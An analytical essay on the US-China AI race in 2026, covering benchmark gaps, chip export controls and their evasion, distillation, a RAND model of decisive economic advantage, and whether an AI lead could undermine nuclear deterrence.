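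The two estimates for Kimi K3 differ because the indices contain different tasks. According to scaling01, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of tasks for AI agents and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. It beat the best American models at building the visible part of websites, a result that helped inspire Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in advanced mathematics, Kimi K3 trailed an American model seven months older.

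Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests that CAISI ran with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In the other, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The gap in hacking may still be shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

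Nobody can convert the two percentages into a lead in months. The 3% gap on LiveBench is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and scores bunch together as models approach the maximum of 100. Stanford's figure comes from a leaderboard where users compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. If both answers to an everyday question are good, the vote is weak evidence about which model is better at hard research.

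Comparisons of open and closed models can also mislead, because they leave out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. China's best model may be closer to the frontier than its best open-weight model. The American companies' own open-weight models are further behind. Raschka estimates that the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind.

The gap also shifts with each model release. It looked tiny in July, just after Kimi K3 came out. By late November, after the three big American developers had released new models, it may have been as much as nine months (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). A long average like Epoch's is therefore safer to use than any single month's figure.

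All the figures in months measure how long ago American models were as good as China's best model is now. A government worried about a particular capability needs to know how long it will be before Chinese companies have it too, which can be longer than these figures suggest. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months.

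None of these measures includes unreleased models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company gave it to selected partners. American companies also do more safety testing before release, which scaling01 thinks could hide another month of their lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. The real lead is probably longer than the public one, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

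### Compute, money, electricity and talent

The biggest difference between the United States and China is in compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, which add to the American supply. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened its controls, American companies would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

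Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls, so other estimates are a useful check on its own. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, puts US AI computing power at about 16 times China's and US production at about 50 times China's. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, so it has a position in this debate, but it sells no AI models and its numbers come from other researchers. Those numbers suggest an American advantage at least as large as Anthropic's do.

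The United States has a bigger advantage in making chips than in owning them because Chinese companies use so many American chips. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

American companies also have much more money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, partly because Chinese companies give away many of their best models. They are also in a price war. The Business Times counts more than 1,100 language models in the Chinese market and quotes a Bloomberg analyst who thinks the industry could stay unprofitable until 2030. State funds make up some of the difference, but Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best chips even if they had the money.

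China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this advantage hardly matters at the moment, because industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and a data centre without advanced chips can't do much with the rest. Cheap power does make it easier to run less efficient chips. China's advantage would matter more if it found a large new supply of chips, or if American companies had chips they couldn't use until they got permits and power connections.

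Talent is more evenly spread. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, but many of them work in America. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still there. Those who returned include the head of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist. But Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. A shortage of chips also makes it harder to recruit researchers, who need chips to test their ideas.

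Researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States, so the American lead depends partly on their willingness to stay. If immigration rules or political suspicion drove many of them out, the United States would lose talent and China would probably gain some of it. Qian doubts this could happen fast enough to matter in the near future.

Data gives neither country a clear advantage. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train on mostly the same web data. Frontier companies now spend more compute on later stages of training, which need specialised exercises and expert examples. Chinese companies still buy some of this material abroad because domestic suppliers are at an early stage.

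### How export controls work

The United States tries to keep its lead in compute through export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods to named countries. These goods include advanced chips, the memory they need and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. It wanted to stop China from buying or making these chips.

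The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon. Light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller circuits, so more of them fit on a chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has stopped it from selling them to China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers instead use older machines with deep ultraviolet light. To print an advanced chip, they must expose the silicon several times, which takes longer and causes more defects. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

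AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that supply the processor with data. Without enough of it, even a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that a December 2024 rule restricted exports of this memory to China. The rule also extended American jurisdiction to more goods made in other countries.

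### The rules in force now

In December 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that companies may sell to China is the H200, which is powerful but no longer Nvidia's best. The Commerce Department used to refuse such sales by default, but since January 2026 it has judged each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include that shipments to China can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States, and that independent testers in the United States must check the chips.

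By 11 May 2026, the department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD to companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Far fewer seem to have reached mainland China, partly because the Chinese government restricts imports to help its own chipmakers. About 600,000 H200 chips were still in Hong Kong because the government hadn't yet allowed them in. In November, Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping the chips to China but didn't publicly explain why.

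Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. A rule in force since 19 November restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among them.

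Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient is an American company. The Commerce Department will decide case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences it grants.

Congress is considering another bill, the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML and other toolmakers from selling China most of the deep ultraviolet machines it can still buy. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would also stop them from servicing the machines China already has. Allied governments would have eight months to adopt similar rules. The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill. As of early December, Congress had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost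 always passes.

### Do the controls work?

Export controls seem to restrict what Chinese companies can do. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese AI companies call the shortage of compute a chief obstacle and blame the controls for it. They have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in public, although they might hope to persuade their government to help. China's memory problem is also severe. Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

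Chinese companies also work hard to get around the controls. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the trained model home. This year, Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work. Nvidia designs these cards for games and graphics, and they fall just below the legal limit.

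Smuggling is another way around the controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. In a separate case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Investigators also found Nvidia's banned B300 chips in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Tom's Hardware).

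Better enforcement can reduce this traffic. Malaysia began requiring export permits after the United States threatened to restrict AI chip sales to the country. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of the trade may have moved to other countries.

Renting computing power has been the biggest loophole. Most of it is in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models. ByteDance also uses a group of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal to rent from the American company Oracle. It is too early to know how much of this the November rule will stop.

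### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Critics argue that export controls push China to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on America or its allies. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes experts who expect American pressure to speed up China's move to domestic chips. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media make such arguments to influence American policy. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, also argues that shutting out American chipmakers helps their Chinese competitors, though he too has a commercial interest.

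Independent evidence supports part of the argument. The broker Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on deep ultraviolet machines before the rules could get stricter, and now have at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. If ASML had to stop servicing these machines, a Chinese company might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to copy them.

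However, China's large state programmes for chipmaking began years before the American controls. China was going to pursue self-sufficiency anyway, as its limits on H200 imports also suggest. Having more Chinese-made tools has not yet led to many competitive AI chips. A Bernstein analyst says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the machines they have. If the forecast for Huawei is right, its output will fall further behind Nvidia's in 2027.

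Both sides could be right over different periods. The controls may weaken China for the next few years and leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. In that case, they would serve the United States well if advanced AI arrives by 2030 and much less well if it takes until 2040.

### How a lead gets lost

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. Based on compute alone, researchers would expect them to be about 13 months behind, according to 80,000 Hours, but the measured gap is about six and a half months. Distillation may explain much of the difference. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic reports that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic's May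 2026 paper describes Chinese companies creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap, which 80,000 Hours equates to having four times as many chips. This is consistent with the other numbers. If a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which is half of 13. The estimates match so closely that they may not be independent.

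The effect of distillation is hard to isolate. Even without it, catching up is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works. Chinese companies may also do well on popular benchmarks because they train specifically for them, as scaling01 notes.

Companies can only distil a model they can use, so they learn nothing directly from one that its developer keeps secret. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, which leaves a copier with fewer good examples.

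Stealing a model's weights, or trained parameters, would be much worse for the leader. A thief with enough chips could run an exact copy, even of an unreleased model. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure to benefit China. Anthropic doesn't mention any Chinese theft of a frontier model's weights in its paper, although an example would have strengthened its case.

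Ideas spread through published research too. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and developers everywhere could build on it. American companies now keep more of their methods secret, but this doesn't always hold competitors back for long, because knowing that an approach works is sometimes enough to reproduce it. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, DeepSeek released a model trained to reason at length before many American companies did.

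An open-weight release makes the whole model available to anyone. Such releases currently do little to reduce the United States' lead, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and American companies keep their best models closed. American developers can study a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K3 as easily as Chinese developers can.

### Could the lead grow to 12 to 24 months?

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. This lead is forward-looking, meaning that China would not have capabilities similar to those of American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The fairest comparison is therefore with scaling01's projection of 11 months for Mythos Preview, which is already close to the lower end of the range. The upper end would exceed any gap since 2023 on Epoch AI's backward-looking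 measure, which has never been above 14 months in that period.

The table uses the compute figures for a rough test, on the assumptions that each doubling of the American compute advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead and that distillation, if it continues, halves that lead.

| American compute advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 times (the study Anthropic cites) | 11 months | 6 months |
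| 16 times (today, according to 80,000 Hours) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50 times (today's advantage in production) | 18 months | 9 months |
| 170 times | 24 months | 12 months |

If this is about right, completely stopping distillation would barely bring the lead into Anthropic's range at today's level of compute. The 11-fold advantage in Anthropic's paper would not be enough. A lead of 18 months would require China to have only the chips it makes itself, and 24 months would require more than ten times today's advantage. The calculation leaves out talent and new ideas, and it would underestimate the lead if American AI began to speed up American research much more than Chinese AI sped up Chinese research.

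For China's compute to fall that far behind, the American government would have to refuse chips to Chinese-linked buyers consistently. It has not done so: by May 2026 it had approved more than 1,100 times as many chips for these buyers as the threshold in its new rule on rented chips. It would also have to catch most smugglers and persuade the Dutch and other allies to restrict more chipmaking machines. Chinese chipmakers, meanwhile, would have to fail to get around their problems with lithography and memory.

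American AI companies would also have to recognise distillation among millions of ordinary customers, or sell their best models less widely. They would have to protect their weights against a determined government and keep the Chinese-born researchers who do so much of their work. And they would have to keep up their pace, unless the slowdown Amodei wants held back Chinese companies equally.

A lead that depends on American chip controls is not locked in, because it could shrink again after the next change of policy. The American government published worldwide chip controls in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce them. It opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, then restricted access to rented chips in November.

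Anthropic's claim will face an early test on 7 April 2027. If no Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview by then, its lead will have reached 12 months.

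## When a head start can no longer be overtaken

A lead in AI becomes permanent when it grows faster than rivals can close it, and its initial length matters less. Rivals can catch up with a country that is two years ahead if technology spreads quickly, but a lead of a few months could become permanent if each gain helps the leader make the next one sooner. The response window closes once no one can stop that process.

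### Do technological leads last?

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that electricity, cars and computers made Edison, Ford and Gates rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and all developed countries now have all three. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can steal or copy what it lacks. The comparison would fail only if AI improved itself so quickly that being six months behind meant missing a whole era of technology. Writing when GPT-4 was new, Alexander doubted that this would happen while compute was scarce.

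*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the opposite view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, after which any gap between the leader and the rest would widen by itself. The leader would then use its AI to improve its weapons and factories until it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and shut down their AI projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one actor to dominate the world.

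Anthropic predicted, in a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The measured lead shows no sign of this yet, as Chinese models are roughly as far behind as they have been on average since 2023.

### A model of two economies

Both views could be right under different conditions, which Sytsma (2026) tries to identify in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any job a person can. Sytsma examines whether the leader's head start would last, not which country will develop such AI first.

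The leader can have better technology (x), use AI more widely in its economy (z) or have more hardware to run AI on (h). Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm, so 0 means that the two economies are level and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Together, the gaps determine y, the gap in income. Once the initial head start has faded, they change like this:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = λz·z + ρ·x − τ·(z − h)

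dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y

The three λs are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years as the follower copies the leader and does its own research. Sytsma points out in a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that Britain lost its monopoly in machinery and America its dominance in semiconductors in this way. If λx is positive, the gap widens because the leader's better AI does better AI research, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion.

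The other letters link the gaps to one another. β measures how much AI improves with use, ρ how much use grows as technology improves, and μ how much extra income turns into extra hardware. τ is a brake that applies only when the gap in use is larger than the gap in hardware. The leader then can't run all the AI it wants to and learns only from what it does run, so h replaces z in the first equation.

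A decisive economic advantage exists when these feedbacks make the leader's advantage grow and the follower can't realistically do anything to restore the balance. Even if λx is negative, this can happen in two ways. If there is enough hardware, the condition is

βρ > λx·λz

In words, the leader's technology and its use of AI improve each other faster than the follower can close both gaps. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. For example, if λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.225, the right side is about 0.034, so β and ρ need to be only about 0.2 each. With β at 0.2, a leader whose AI gives it twice the follower's effective workforce gains about 15% a year on the follower's technology.

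If hardware is short, the condition is

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

Here the leader earns more, spends the money on chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and then earns even more. The leader pulls away if this loop is stronger than the spread of technology and the follower's own building. A shortage of hardware therefore doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the richer country can end its own shortage first by buying more. With λx still at −0.15, λh at −0.235 and μ at 0.05, the leader pulls away only if β is above about 0.56, which means AI has to learn much more from use than in the flywheel example.

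If λx is positive, both conditions hold for every combination of values that Sytsma tries, and the gap always grows. Whether λx is positive depends partly on r, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research and r is below 1, the leader's progress slows as it advances and the follower gains on it. If r is instead above 1, the leader pulls away unless the follower can copy fast enough, for example through distillation or theft, to keep λx negative.

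### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to new opportunities either quickly or slowly.

The two economies converged in about 21% of the runs. In another 28%, the gap was on course to keep growing, but after 20 years the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average. In the remaining 2,024 runs, about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades to reach that ratio.

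An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap. In 80 of the other 82, the hardware loop drove the gap. The flywheel drove it in only two, because a leader that uses more and more AI soon runs short of hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the shorter article, reports a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

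The length of the head start made almost no difference to whether the economies converged, but it did affect how far apart they ended up. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a 24-month one. If the model is right, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would put the United States further ahead, but it wouldn't make the lead permanent if it would otherwise have shrunk.

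### Acting late and acting early

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial slows the leader's research and limits its hardware. Ecosystem containment uses measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented the 100-fold gap by year 20, in runs that would otherwise have reached it.

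| Policy at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial can break the loop between income, hardware and learning if there is no explosion. If there is one, the gap grows because λx is positive, and medium denial lowers λx by only 0.04. For example, a λx of 0.30 would fall to 0.26, and the leader would continue to pull away. The 6.2% therefore depends on how much Sytsma assumes governments can slow the leader's research. The 67.5% is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

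Acting earlier helps most when there is an explosion. In runs with one, strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if the follower acted while the gap was small. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but this is less clear in runs without an explosion. In those, delaying strong denial made little difference at first, and even at a fivefold gap, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial.

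A real follower could respond before its rival was five times as rich, for example if it saw evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, such as METR found at Anthropic. But it might have no way to deny the leader any resources. The United States is currently in the lead and also has the most power to restrict advanced chips. The test is therefore a better guide to what the United States could do about a Chinese lead than to what China could do about an American one.

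### How much depends on the inputs

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and a positive λx makes a run diverge whatever the other values are, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were bound to diverge. The high share of divergent runs is largely a result of the chosen range.

The lower end of the range comes from research on how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete. The upper end is closer to a guess. Sytsma starts from software progress equivalent to doubling compute every six months and assumes that automated research makes it four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself. The result is 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. However, this figure is the amount by which the gap grows in a year, whereas λx is the gap's growth in proportion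 to its current size. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

Readers who disagree with the range can use their own odds that λx is positive. The next table assumes that runs with positive λx and runs with negative λx each have the same outcomes as in the simulations.

| Chance that λx is positive | Economies converge | 100-fold gap by year 20 |
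|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (the range in the model) | 21% | 51% |
| 50% | 28% | 42% |
| 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 0% | 56% | 5% |

Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. These forecasts show how much informed people disagree, though they are not estimates of λx. At 20%, convergence is more than twice as likely as a 100-fold gap, but at 50% it is the less likely of the two.

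Some other assumptions probably exaggerate the divergence too. In the model, AI replaces human labour completely. If some work still needed people, extra AI would add less to output, and the feedbacks that depend on using it would be weaker, although Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage would still be possible. The model also assumes that the follower never tries harder as it falls further behind. If it did, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. Finally, the model assumes that AI stays under human control, but a leader that lost control of its AI wouldn't have an advantage.

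### Could a lead of months defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even a country 100 times richer than its rival might not be able to give that rival orders. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can threaten nuclear escalation over anything it cares about enough. The threat works because enough Russian weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. To have a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power, a country would need to destroy, disable or intercept nearly all of that power's nuclear weapons.

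Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 predictions about AI were reportedly influential in Washington, thinks superintelligence would make it possible to neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons. As Goldstein and Salib (2025) summarise the idea in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, AI would find the weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Robot factories could also build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it. If progress stayed at ten times today's pace for at least seven months, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at today's pace.

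Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any country could get far enough ahead. Very advanced AI might defeat a country with today's AI but not one whose AI is only slightly worse, so the leader might need to be many steps ahead. Rivals could prevent that by distilling the leader's model or stealing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might not help the leader either, because hurried development makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI.

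Theft would be less useful to a follower if progress were very fast, since the leader could have a much better model by the time the follower got the stolen one running. Sabotage doesn't have this problem, but it could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their points is conclusive. They also concede that AI could weaken deterrence by locating missiles and submarines, and that a country might attack first if it merely believed its rival could do this.

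Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is enormous and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one could lose dozens of cities. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, add that the defender can jam sensors and play recordings of submarines as decoys, often without the best AI. Destroying the enemy's command network might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

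Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks the cost of countering nuclear weapons protects them more than physics does. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always win by building more missiles. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut military hardware to about a tenth of its current cost by doing most of the engineering and paperwork. The country ahead in AI could then afford radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

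A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. In Pimpale's example of a clear advantage, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving is ambitious. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two space launch companies Pimpale examines. Eliminating all of that spending would make their products two to three times cheaper, and the rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts.

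Satellites, drones and interceptors would also take years to build, and rivals would notice them being built. A lead of months is more dangerous if the breakthrough is in software. AI might suddenly become much better at interpreting data that a country's sensors already collect, and its rivals might not know that their submarines had become easier to find. AI might also be used to hack into command networks and delay the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Armed forces need time to test and adopt a new capability, however fast the AI improves. Even when the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, during parts of the Cold War, it could not have destroyed them all at once.

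A lead of months is therefore unlikely to defeat nuclear deterrence, but it could be valuable. Goldstein and Salib expect the country with the best AI to win more proxy wars, since countries don't start nuclear wars over them. If the United States came second, it could still defend its own territory but might not be able to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country that feared for its deterrent could let more officers order a launch, or set its missiles to fire automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. Even a country that had lost the race could take these measures, since neither requires advanced AI, but both would increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

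### Inventing AI and putting it to use

Being first might matter less than putting the technology to use. Schneider and Mittelsteadt made this case in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* during the Biden administration, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's work. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead of the United States in chemical discoveries, but the Americans trained more chemical engineers, who applied European discoveries across many industries. The United States later outcompeted Japan in computing by training more engineers and attracting them from abroad. Electricity took more than 50 years to transform manufacturing, because factories had to change their layout, workers had to learn new skills, and someone had to build power stations.

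Ding has also studied military power with Allan Dafoe, in work that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite. Based on past technologies, Ding and Dafoe doubt that AI would quickly give one country military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and AI can't mass-produce those quickly while robotics improves slowly.

If Ding is right, a democracy could develop advanced AI first and still lose most of the benefit to a country that used it better, or come second and do well. A government that missed its response window would still have years to train workers and help companies reorganise. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma suggests that China could gain an advantage this way, because it is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale. The simulations give only modest support to the idea that such an advantage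 would be decisive, since only about 5% of the runs without an intelligence explosion reached a 100-fold gap. But a country can gain a lot from using AI well even if its lead isn't permanent.

These historical cases are a poor guide to AI research, where companies adopt their own newest models immediately. If that research sped up enough, the leading country could widen its lead while the rest of its economy was still learning to use last year's models.

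Using AI widely also takes a lot of chips. The American advantage in computing power, about 16-fold by one estimate, would help the United States use advanced AI as well as develop it. China could offset some of this advantage by using smaller models, which need less computing power, or by renting chips abroad, which American rules have restricted since November.

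## What governments can add, and how quickly

In a short response window, a government can do little except redirect existing chips, data centres, money and people. A new data centre typically takes about two years to build and a chip factory takes longer, so they help only if the window is long or construction began before it opened. Legal disputes also take time, because a company can challenge an order in court and leave the question unresolved for months.

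### The available levers

The table goes roughly from the lightest intervention to the heaviest and gives the main legal basis or current use of each.

| Lever | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants and public compute | Annual budgets, with about $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in 2025 | State budgets, plus local vouchers that help small companies rent compute | EuroHPC, a joint body that runs supercomputers under Article 187 of the EU treaty |
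| Purchasing | Federal procurement law, with military AI contracts of up to $200 million each | Government Procurement Law, which favours domestic products | EU procurement directives, with most buying done by member states |
| Loans, shares and land | Chips Act of 2022, with $39 billion for chip factories | State investment funds, mainly for chips | Chips Act of 2023, and a planned €20 billion for very large AI data centres |
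| Emergency production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 | Priority orders for chips in a declared crisis, under the Chips Act |
| Security requirements | Contract terms and export law | Cybersecurity and data security laws | AI Act, which requires cybersecurity for the most capable models |
| Merging companies' efforts | Defense Production Act, which can shield joint work from antitrust law | State shareholdings and Party committees inside companies | Exemptions from competition law under Article 101 |
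| Government-run project | Money and authority from Congress | A decision by the Party leadership | Member states, which keep responsibility for national security |

Public money is mostly small next to private spending. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and 100 megawatts is no longer enough to train frontier models. The American Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, has 278 projects at 342 institutions. Its partners have committed more than $800 million in computing power, models and funding, according to *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?* from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. One such data centre would earn that in about four months.

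China spends much more through the state, especially on chips. It has put in over $150 billion since 2014, or around $13 billion a year, and in 2024 it added a package worth up to $47.5 billion. Much of this money buys shares. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, invests in chipmakers and their suppliers. China can build more factories with more money, but it can't quickly replace the lithography machines it can't import.

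China's AI+ programme, published by the State Council, China's cabinet, in August 2025, promotes the use of AI. It aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 in six areas, including science, industry and public administration. The programme has no single budget, and ministries and provinces have to find the money. It could help China benefit from advanced AI, whoever develops it, but it adds little to China's chance of developing it first.

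The European Union has money and a plan but has been slow to build. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, the very large data centres in the table. That month, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and by December it was running an estimated 100,000 of them. By June 2026, work on the gigafactories had not begun.

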